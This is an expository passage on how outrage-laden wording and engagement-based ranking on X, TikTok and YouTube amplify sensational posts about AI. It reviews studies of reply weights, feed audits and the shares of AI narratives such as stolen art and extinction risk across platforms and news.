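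The figures are also averages, and shares are very unevenly distributed. About 70% of the tweets in the 2017 study got no retweets. If someone's sober posts average half a share, adding three angry words to each would raise the average to about 0.7, and most of the posts would still get no shares.

The formula also cannot hold for every number of words. It implies that ten moral-emotional words would more than triple a post's shares even at the pooled rate, but *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* refers to a "moral penalty", where too much moral language reduces sharing. In the 2017 data, moral-emotional words increased sharing less in tweets that contained a link, at least for climate change and same-sex marriage. Posts about test results will often link to the report, so the effect may be smaller for them.

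The accusatory post also adds a verdict the tests don't support, which makes it sensational even though its figures are correct. Thirty failures in 1,000 trials may be a serious problem, but they don't show that anyone is evil, and the company may have published the number itself.

### How likes teach people to be angry

People can see which of their posts do well. If their angry posts get more likes, they may write more of them, perhaps without deciding to.

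The clearest evidence comes from politicians. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) used software to rate the incivility of all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009. Incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and the more of these politicians got for being uncivil, the more uncivil they were afterwards. This doesn't prove that the likes and retweets caused the later incivility, because a bitter election could increase both. Incivility also isn't quite the same as moral outrage. But the incentive has not gone away. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than legislative achievements.

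Outrage also helps false stories spread. In a 2024 *Science* study of Facebook and Twitter, McLoughlin and colleagues found that sources of misinformation provoked more outrage than trustworthy sources did, and that people would share outrageous misinformation without reading it first. Outrage helped misinformation spread at least as much as it helped trustworthy news, so accurate stories can benefit from it too. Misinformation has an advantage partly because the people who write it can make it as infuriating as they like.

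### Is X getting angrier?

In April 2026 Social Media Today reported that researchers at Harvard and elsewhere had studied anger in some 3 million posts on X. According to the article, the share of citizens' policy posts that expressed anger rose from 20% to 50% between 2013 and 2025.

*Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of 690,000 tweets on policy subjects, from January 2013 to January 2025, and a separate sample of 3 million tweets about climate change that ends in April 2023. Anger roughly doubled in the policy tweets but rose by only 30% in the climate tweets. The policy search terms included immigration, crime, tax and health, but nothing about AI.

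About 80% of the rise in anger came from the same people getting angrier, and the rest from changes in who was posting. We would expect this if likes and retweets were training people to be angrier, but also if people had more to be angry about. In his *Financial Times* column *Rage in the age of X*, Tim Harford (2026) allows that real problems and the influence of Donald Trump may both have contributed. He also points out that anger rose much less in politicians' speeches in Congress than in their tweets, which suggests that the medium plays some part.

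The estimates have changed as the project developed. Harford reports that citizens' angry tweets were nearly 90% more likely to be retweeted than unemotional ones. In *The Rise of Anger* (2026), the newest version, the advantage is about 60%. That version also uses tweets from people matched to electoral registers, among whom the share of angry sentences rose by 35%, much less than a rise from 20% to 50%. In every version, anger rises and angry posts get more retweets, but the exact sizes are too uncertain to rely on until the paper is final.

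### AI stories with and without a culprit

Moral-emotional words such as "shame" and "punish" make sense when somebody did something wrong, but they sound odd in a report of a measured failure rate or an accident. So a story with a culprit probably spreads more easily. We can check this idea against two studies from outside AI.

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) analysed 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Some events involved misconduct by frontline officials such as police officers, so readers would tend to blame individuals. Others involved education policy, where the blame falls on rules and institutions. One more moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34% more reposts for the misconduct events but only 4% more for the education events.

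A third group of events, about gender-based violence, doesn't fit the simple version of the idea. Those stories have culprits as well as social causes, and moral-emotional words in posts about them were associated with 16% fewer reposts. The topics differ in many other ways too, and the researchers suggest that Chinese moderation may hold back posts that blame the system.

In the second study, an experiment from the Harvard project, Algan and colleagues showed Americans videos about wildfires in California. One video showed desperate people trapped by the flames. Another added a culprit, the electricity company PG&E, which had failed to replace worn-out parts on its power lines, and accused the government of favouring corporations. The first video mostly made people afraid and had no detectable effect on their views. The second made them angry and strengthened their belief in human-caused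 climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to change their own habits. The experiment measured opinions, not shares, but it shows that naming a culprit can change how people respond to the same disaster.

None of this research measured how moral-emotional wording affects the spread of AI posts, so applying it to them is inference. A story about artists robbed by AI companies has a victim, a culprit and a side to join, and people already talk about it in those terms. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces replies to someone who had announced a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. One called it "disgusting and a slap in the face" to people who do their own work, and another called it a "vile/unethical" stunt.

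The extinction-risk narrative can be told as an accident in which a system slips out of human control although nobody wanted that to happen, a version that naturally evokes fear. It can also be told as "these companies are gambling with our lives", which gives readers a culprit to be angry at. If the political findings carry over, the second version should get more shares, mainly from people who already distrust the companies. The popular version of the argument would then shift towards the recklessness of executives and away from the technical reasons why a system might be hard to control, and someone who saw only that version might think that replacing a few executives would solve the problem.

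*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. The researchers rated 30% of posts as toxic in 21 polarised communities, which include both opponents and defenders of AI, compared with 4.4% in four general AI communities. Toxicity is not the same as moral-emotional language, and these rates don't show that toxic posts spread further. They do suggest that accusations about AI would find willing audiences among both opponents and defenders of AI.

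Blaming someone isn't always sensational, because sometimes someone is at fault. If documents showed that the company in the worked example had known about the 30 failures and hidden them, a call to punish it would fit the evidence much better. The predicted boost in shares would stay the same, because the post would contain the same number of moral-emotional words.

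## How feeds rank posts and what ranking amplifies

The research on wording covers how people respond to posts they have seen, but on most platforms a ranking system determines who sees a post. X is the easiest platform to study because it has published much of its code, first in 2023, then in a large update in 2025, and again in 2026 after a redesign.

### From a huge pool of posts to one screen

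X (2026) describes the current design in the notes to its code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software looks up which accounts they follow and what they have recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search through everyone else's posts. The search turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Someone who often replies to posts about chatbots could get a stranger's post about METR's chart this way, without following anyone who works on AI. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the 2025 version gathered about 1,700 candidates each time.

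The software next removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked account or containing a word the user has muted. A neural network of the type behind chatbots then estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways. Eleven suggest interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, or lingering on the post ("dwelling"). The other four are clicking "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

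A formula combines the 15 predictions into one score. The software lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that one person doesn't fill the feed, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It then checks the highest-scoring posts for spam, violence and posts that have been deleted. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X selects 50 posts and shows 35, so this last check can remove some without leaving gaps. Finally, the software mixes in adverts and suggestions of accounts to follow.

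None of the filters X lists checks whether a claim is true. X also says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so the feed can favour frightening posts about AI without anyone at X writing a rule that favours them. If people with a certain history tend to reply to such posts, the network learns to predict those replies.

### The scoring formula

The score of a post for one user is

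score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the reactions. The probabilities are forecasts about the user. The weights are the company's decision about how much each reaction should count.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5. A 1% chance of a reply therefore added as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. The reply weight may have been higher at first, since an early analysis, NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, valued a reply at 27 reposts. It valued a reply that the post's author responded to at 75 reposts, which gave authors a reason to argue with their critics. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's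 Leadership* lists weights of −74 for negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", and −369 for a report.

These numbers are out of date. Li and Gao note that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026, though the formula still adds up weighted predictions.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered the formula the most important part of the 2023 release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, he welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets people teach the system what they don't want. He also welcomed the fact that Twitter didn't seem to predict whether someone would pause on a post while scrolling, since rewarding pauses promotes things people can't help staring at. X's list of predictions now includes these pauses. This change may help frightening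 posts about AI, which can hold someone's attention without getting any replies, but X's notes don't include the weight for pauses.

### Two posts about one test

Two writers might post about the company's test results from the earlier example. One writes, "In 1,000 tests, the new model broke its instructions 30 times." The other writes, "It has begun. AI is refusing to obey us and nobody can stop it." The second post is sensational, and people argue in the replies, some agreeing and others pointing out that the model followed its instructions 97% of the time.

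The table shows both posts' scores for one user. The weights are X's from 2023, but the probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out the other reactions.

| Reaction | Weight (2023) | Sober post: probability | Sober post: points | Alarming post: probability | Alarming post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
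| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.0675 | 2% | 0.270 |
| *Subtotal* | | | *0.0975* | | *0.295* |
| "Not interested" | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0235** | | **−0.001** |

Before the last reaction is counted, the alarming post scores three times as high as the sober one. It gets fewer likes and no more reposts, so its whole lead comes from replies. The formula gives a reply saying "that isn't what the test found" the same weight as one saying "I'm terrified", so people who correct the post help it spread.

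Cutting only the reply weight to 5.0 would shrink the lead, but the alarming post would still score 0.125 against 0.055. With these probabilities, the sober post would score higher only if the reply weight fell below about 0.33, which is less than the weight of a like.

Counting "not interested" clicks moves the sober post above the alarming one. Out of every 1,000 people like this user, 15 more would reply to the alarming post than to the sober one, but three more would dismiss it, and those dismissals outweigh the replies. At a reply weight of 5.0, one extra dismissal per 1,000 would be enough to reverse the order.

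This could explain why, in the study of misleading posts on X, negative posts got more reposts but fewer impressions than neutral ones. Some people may have shared those posts while many others dismissed them. The study's data didn't include dismissals, so this is a guess.

The probabilities would be different for another user, and for someone who reads AI news but never argues online, the sober post might rank higher even without the penalty. A score three times as high also doesn't mean three times as many views. Narayanan made this point about paying subscribers, whose scores Twitter multiplied by two to four. Their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because each reaction to a post changes what the system predicts next.

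### What the published code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer tested how much an outsider can learn from the 2025 version of X's code, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the model or data behind it. In 13 places they could trace no further because the running code needs something X had not published, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting.

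The parts of X's system that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X made this worse by using its own language model, Grok, to label and moderate posts. Outsiders can see that Grok attaches labels to a post about an AI takeover, but not how it chooses them. They also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

The 2026 release includes a small trained version of the model X uses, so anyone can run the search and ranking steps. The notes from May give no weights. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* (2026) reports that the May release also left out thresholds and the age at which posts expire.

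Published code also becomes outdated quickly. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to repeat the release every four weeks, but the notes list only one update by mid-May.

### Followers and watch time

A chronological feed favors writers who have many followers and post often. A research group that publishes one careful report a month will barely appear in it, while a commentator who posts 30 times a day can fill it. Followers matter less on X's ranked feed, because the system can show a post to people who don't follow the writer if it predicts they will react.

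TikTok's main feed depends even less on whom people follow. According to a 2021 report cited in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, TikTok's software predicted how long each user would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it. *AutoLike* (2025) describes earlier research that found that TikTok personalized 30% to 50% of the videos it delivered, and that likes and follows had the greatest effect. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they ranked videos by expected watch time, partly because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles. These descriptions are old, and the companies change their systems often.

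A watch-time system can promote a video even if nobody replies to it. A viewer who is quietly frightened by a clip about AI counts as much as a furious one who watches for equally long. Ranking by watch time also rewards suspense. A presenter can keep people watching by promising that the last finding is the one that scared the researchers, even if that isn't true.

Ranking by watch time can favour either long explanations or short alarming clips, depending on how the platform measures it. Suppose people watch a ten-minute explanation of METR's chart for three minutes on average, and a one-minute clip predicting disaster for 45 seconds. If the platform counts seconds, the explanation scores four times as high as the clip, but if it counts the proportion watched, the clip scores 75% and the explanation 30%.

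### How ranked feeds differ from chronological ones

Researchers can avoid some of the gaps in published code by measuring what feeds show. Huszár and colleagues measured how much Twitter's ranking amplified tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. For comparison, they used the 1% of users whom the company had left on the chronological feed, nearly two million daily active accounts.

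Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing rival. The gap was widest in Canada, where it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which counts against the popular idea that it always favours extremes.

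But party made no detectable difference to the amplification of individual politicians. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people on the chronological feed and 200 in an equally large group on the ranked feed, an amplification of 100% each. If they reach the same people on both feeds, their party's reach doubles from 100 to 200. If their audiences are the same on the chronological feed but separate on the ranked one, the party's reach goes from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. In the same way, ranking could spread extinction warnings to many more people overall without much increasing the reach of the typical person who writes them.

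Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared who wrote the posts in X's ranked and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, hundreds of their participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often and posts from entertainment accounts 21.5% more often. If posts about AI follow this pattern, people on the ranked feed are less likely to see a newspaper's report of an AI test and more likely to see a campaigner's comment on it. They would then get less of the reporting they need to check whether the comment is right.

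### What people react to and what they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement-based ranking gives people what they want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order.

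The people who wrote the ranked tweets came across as angrier than those who wrote the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), or about half the usual variation between tweets. For political tweets the gap was 0.75 SD. Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. This is better evidence about ranking than the retweet studies, because each person's two feeds start from the same list of followed accounts. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the study covered only one point in time.

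Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed of AI posts built this way might be calmer, but enthusiasts could miss warnings and worried readers could miss good news.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X users' feeds with their values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 American users answered a questionnaire about 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security, and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then scored how closely each person's values matched those in the posts in their feed,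 from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

Posts by the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. For the values that ranking amplified, the correlation was −0.15, so the feed tended to promote posts that conflicted with users' stated values. The conflict was clearer for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. These correlations are weak, so they describe a tendency across many users and are a poor guide to any one person's feed.

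*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when users reordered their feeds by values they chose themselves, the new order had no correlation with X's.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted slightly with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but X weighted them heavily, so arguing with a post could have led X to show more posts like it. The data cover only 961 reactions from 149 people, and the researchers say that nobody has yet tested the mechanism directly. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the study in saying that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, which isn't true of their likes and reposts.

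Li and Gao take nearly the opposite view of replies. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones because writing takes effort. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with those linking to low-credibility websites and 46% with those linking to high-credibility ones. Because X's formula adds up weighted predictions for each kind of engagement, many predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. In a simulation of the 2023 system, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. A rule that holds a post back until the system expects enough replies and quotes did reduce the advantage.

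I doubt this rule would work well for AI posts. In the worked example, the sensational post has four times as many expected replies as the sober one, so a rule that demands replies could hold back the sober post. Li and Gao judged tweets by the websites they linked to, but a sensational claim about a real test can link to a respectable report. A better rule would have to distinguish thoughtful replies from angry ones.

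Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait on the platform, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that in July 2026 X began multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His post gave no data, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* casts doubt on the improvement, based on its writer's own feed. Even if Bier is right, the change favors friends' posts over strangers' posts, so it doesn't help a stranger's sober post about an AI test compete with another stranger's alarming one.

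### Does changing the ranking change people?

The best evidence on how ranking affects readers comes from two experiments on X. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. They were, for example, 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching off the ranked feed had no detectable effect on the views of people who had been using it.

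The researchers think the ranked feed introduces people to new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people keep following them. A user who discovers and follows several accounts predicting an AI catastrophe could likewise keep seeing their posts after switching to the chronological feed. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline, since ranking has already influenced whom people follow. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because X's default is the ranked feed and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological one.

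The second experiment changed the ranking itself. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 for the study *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in its final form in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

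People who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the opposing party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5 points. Both effects are small, and both confidence intervals come close to zero, though the researchers compare the effects to about three years of change in American polarization. People also reported about five points less anger while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and five points more when they saw extra ones, but these differences had disappeared by the end of the study.

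Pushing hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This is encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to try it, but the study may have been too small to confirm a real drop in reposts. The repost rate was 0.74% in the control group and 0.46% among people who saw fewer hostile posts. The researchers also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a platform that rewards engagement may promote politics in general without favouring the most hostile posts.

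### The missing audit of AI posts

These studies mainly cover politics, and no published audit appears to isolate posts about AI. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) also covers disputes other than AI, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such audits reproduce poorly and quickly go out of date.

The political findings about the weight on replies and the fall in posts from news organizations probably apply to AI posts too, because neither effect depends on a post's subject. We can infer very little about AI posts from the advantage for right-wing parties. Anger at the other party may not have a close equivalent in arguments about AI either, since people who fear extinction and people who complain about copied art can vote for anyone.

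An audit could fill the gap with existing methods. Volunteers on X would install an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds at the same time. Coders who didn't know which feed a post came from would label each AI post as an extinction-risk, immediate-harm or benefit narrative. They would then check the post's claim against the source and record whether the post was sensational.

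The audit could then measure amplification for each kind of post with a formula from *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), which compares the posts a reader is shown with those published by the accounts they follow. Suppose the accounts a volunteer follows publish 1,000 posts in a day and X shows the volunteer 100 of them, or 10%. If 20 of the 1,000 are sensational extinction warnings, a feed that showed every kind of post at the same rate would include two. If X shows four, their amplification is 4/2 − 1, or 100%.

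The sample would have to be large, because most posts aren't about AI. If 2% were (a made-up figure for illustration), ten posts from each of the 806 users in Milli and colleagues' study would include about 160 AI posts. Dividing those by three narratives and two tones would leave roughly 27 in each group, too few to conclude much. At the same rate, the first round of Gauthier and colleagues' study, with 100 posts from each of 784 people, would provide about 260 per group.

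This would show which AI posts X amplifies, but not whether their wording is the reason, because alarming writers may have keener followers than sober ones. To test the effect of wording, researchers could write a sober and an alarming post about the same finding, assign them at random to similar accounts and compare how far they spread. Both posts should be accurate so that the experiment doesn't spread false alarm, and this limits how sensational the alarming one can be. Morosini and colleagues' AI agents could serve as some of the readers, but their replies would show only how X responds to the behaviour the researchers gave them.

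Studies of TikTok need a different baseline, because its main feed doesn't start from a list of followed accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act may help. Bekavac and Mayer note that it requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, and gives approved researchers access to non-public data when they need it to study systemic risks. Researchers could use test accounts to compare TikTok with profiling on and off. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used bots that watched about 500 videos a day for a week, so this kind of collection is feasible. The best evidence would come from a platform that kept a random group of users on an unranked feed, as Twitter did from 2016, and let outsiders count the posts about AI in the ranked and unranked feeds.

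## Which AI stories reach people on video platforms, on X and in the news

Until someone runs such an audit, the best evidence comes from researchers who collect AI posts in bulk and sort them by subject. Some count what people make, some what platforms show, and some likes and comments. A story can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### 25,000 videos about AI

*Memes > Doom*, a study by the newsletter Free Systems, gathered about 25,000 AI videos posted on TikTok and YouTube in 2026, with over 2 billion total views. The researchers searched for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the speech with Whisper, a speech-recognition program. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then removed irrelevant videos, judged each remaining video's stance towards AI, checked that judgement in a stricter second pass and assigned a topic from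 a fixed list. The researchers used samples they had checked by hand to set how confident the models had to be. They weighted topics by views, so a video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

The researchers call the two sides "adopters" and "resisters" because "positive" and "negative" didn't describe the videos well. For example, someone who shows viewers how to find a job with ChatGPT is adopting AI without arguing for it. Adopting videos outnumbered resisting ones by about 3 to 1.

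| Videos that adopt AI | Share of side | Videos that resist AI | Share of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Stolen art | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job loss | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Extinction risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

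The named topics cover 96% of the adopting side but only 81% of the resisting side.

Narratives about immediate harms (stolen art, deepfakes, job loss and energy use) make up 60% of the resisting side, against 8% for the extinction-risk narrative. If the 3-to-1 ratio holds for views as well as for the number of videos, extinction risk accounts for about 2% of the whole sample (8% of a quarter). Scientific breakthroughs, which AI companies present as a main reason to build the technology, account for less than 1%.

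The artists are the best organised of the resisters. They share hashtags such as #noAI, urge viewers to commission human artists and coordinate requests to take down AI content. Videos about job loss often blame a named person, such as Mark Zuckerberg, which fits the research on stories with culprits. On TikTok, these videos are often about manual and service jobs, while AI companies mostly warn about office work.

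Many of the most popular videos about AI causing human extinction show famous figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, or summarise their views. Other creators add their own interpretation, and one tells viewers that AI "can be very demonic".

### How solid is 3 to 1?

The ratio depends on the search terms, which Free Systems doesn't list. A search with more enthusiastic terms than hostile ones will find more enthusiastic videos. Searching for emotional words also tends to miss neutral explanations, which might include some of the more careful videos about risk.

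The largest adopting topic, memes and effects, is also the most doubtful. A reader commenting on the study objected that it mixes form with content, because using AI to make a video of dancing pandas reveals little about what the creator thinks of AI. Without memes and effects, the adopters' lead falls from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (3 × 0.57), and without creative tools as well, it falls to about 1.3 to 1.

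Another reader pointed out that the study classified creators but did not consider how audiences responded. A video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" (low-quality AI-made material) counts the same as one that viewers loved.

Weighting by views also favours short clips. Ten minutes of a documentary takes as long to watch as sixty ten-second memes but counts as one view instead of sixty. The study also leaves out older videos that people still watch. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes videos about AI risk, reports more than 10 million views for its 2025 video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Including it would have noticeably raised the extinction-risk share.

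The 8% figure comes from videos collected before September 2026, when the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon brought the extinction argument to a mass audience on X.

### Why polls look gloomier

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who analysed Twitter's code, asked how the Free Systems result fits with polls that find mostly negative views of AI.

People may use AI even though they distrust it. Fortune (2025) described AI as widely adopted but among the least trusted technologies. For example, someone might use ChatGPT to write a job application and still tell a pollster that AI will destroy jobs.

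View totals also differ from polls because they count the same person once for every video watched. Suppose 60 out of 100 people dislike AI and each watch ten hostile AI videos a month, while the other 40 each watch 45 friendly ones. A poll would find a 60% majority against AI, but friendly views would outnumber hostile ones by 1,800 to 600.

Creators may also differ from their viewers in their attitudes to AI. Videos that adopt AI are quick to make with it, so one enthusiast can post several a day, while most people who dislike AI never make a video about it.

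In November 2025, months before the study, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured, Fortune reported. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the funding of groups that warn about AI to a few wealthy donors. By her count, those donors have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were signing up YouTube and TikTok creators, and that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had gained reach with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". But the donors Sacks complains about fund work on existential risk, which accounts for only 8% of the resisting side. The biggest complaint comes from artists, who have their own reasons to be angry. Campaign money may have raised that 8% share, but it explains the rest poorly.

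Survey results also conflict. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Americans generally saw AI as warm and competent, and increasingly so. People can more easily answer positively about whether a chatbot seems friendly than about where the technology is heading.

The polls and the video study could both be right. The gap between use and trust, and the difference between counting people and counting views, could explain most of the mismatch. To check, researchers could survey people about AI and record what appears in the same people's feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did for politics on X.

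### What newspapers worry about

News organisations differ in which AI harms they report. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect the articles reported, and found 47,731 in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

| Type of harm | Share of these articles |
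|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article can appear in several rows, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Economic harm appears in a quarter of the articles, while job loss accounts for 13% of the resisting side on video. Copyright falls under legal harms, but privacy and discrimination dominate that category. The leading complaint on TikTok and YouTube is therefore less prominent in the news, perhaps because anyone can film an angry video about AI art in a minute, while uncovering discrimination by an algorithm takes an investigation.

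The existential share, 7.2%, is close to the 8% on video, but one is a share of articles and the other a share of views, and they come from different years. Both figures suggest that extinction was a minority subject among stories critical of AI.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). By region, European and Middle Eastern outlets gave existential risk the most space (9.0%).

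The categories are rough. GPT-4o put about 15% of 1,060 examples in a plainly wrong category when the team compared its choices with those of human coders. Because of paywalls and dead links, the team also couldn't read about three quarters of the articles it had selected.

Newspapers also write about AI in ways that have little to do with harm. Anthis and colleagues compared 371,312 newspaper articles with 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. The articles had relatively more about components, such as smart speakers and other devices, while the tweets had relatively more about social issues, such as European law. Existential risk was a separate topic on Twitter, with words like "destroy" and "wipe out". The nearest topic in the news was about campaigns, with words like "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons".

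Their interviews with AI professionals suggest that alarming words put some people off. When interviewees discussed the morality of AI, they tended to emphasise either its benefits or its risks, seldom both. One said of words like "catastrophic": "I switch off completely". The headline experiments measure average effects across readers, so a word that increases clicks overall can still put off a particular audience.

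### One subject on five channels

Zhou and colleagues applied the same method to news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, which makes these sources easier to compare than when each study has its own method. They studied only the use of chatbots and similar models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024, and kept 21,773 items.

YouTube and TikTok had the most positive tone and news had the most negative, though news was close to neutral on average. The overall tone became more positive over the two years. The positive tone on video platforms supports Free Systems' finding that video creators mostly embrace AI, and it was found by a different team using a different method. But the tone may be positive partly because the study included only items about using these models for health.

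The channels differed more in which risks they mentioned. About 79% of news articles and 76% of YouTube videos mentioned a risk to the quality of information, such as invented answers. Only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts mentioned harm to the relationships that health care depends on. Yet people discussed chatbots as emotional support most often on these two platforms. About 27% of TikTok videos and 31% of Reddit posts covered therapeutic use, and more than a fifth of each covered companionship.

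Length explains some of this. The average YouTube transcript had about 5,450 words, compared with 276 for TikTok, so a YouTuber has about 20 times as much room to mention a risk. But length can't explain all of it, because press releases mentioned risks more often than Reddit posts despite being only about 60% longer. TikTok and YouTube creators also used more words like "definitely" and fewer like "maybe", which removes the uncertainty that a careful account needs.

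### Reddit, Bluesky and the hole in the data on X

Reddit has the richest recent data on AI harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and flagged 575,000 as being about AI harms. That is 10%, but the study covered only the 1,000 communities where such posts were most common, so the rate across Reddit must be much lower. In a check by hand, about 30% of the flagged posts weren't about AI harm.

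Their data show growing concern about AI agents that leak private information, employers that adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues a chatbot companion. All three are immediate harms, partly because the researchers included hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed distress, such as anxiety or dread. A post arguing that AI might one day escape control would be included if it was panicked but not if it was calm. The dataset therefore can't show how much of Reddit's discussion of extinction is calm.

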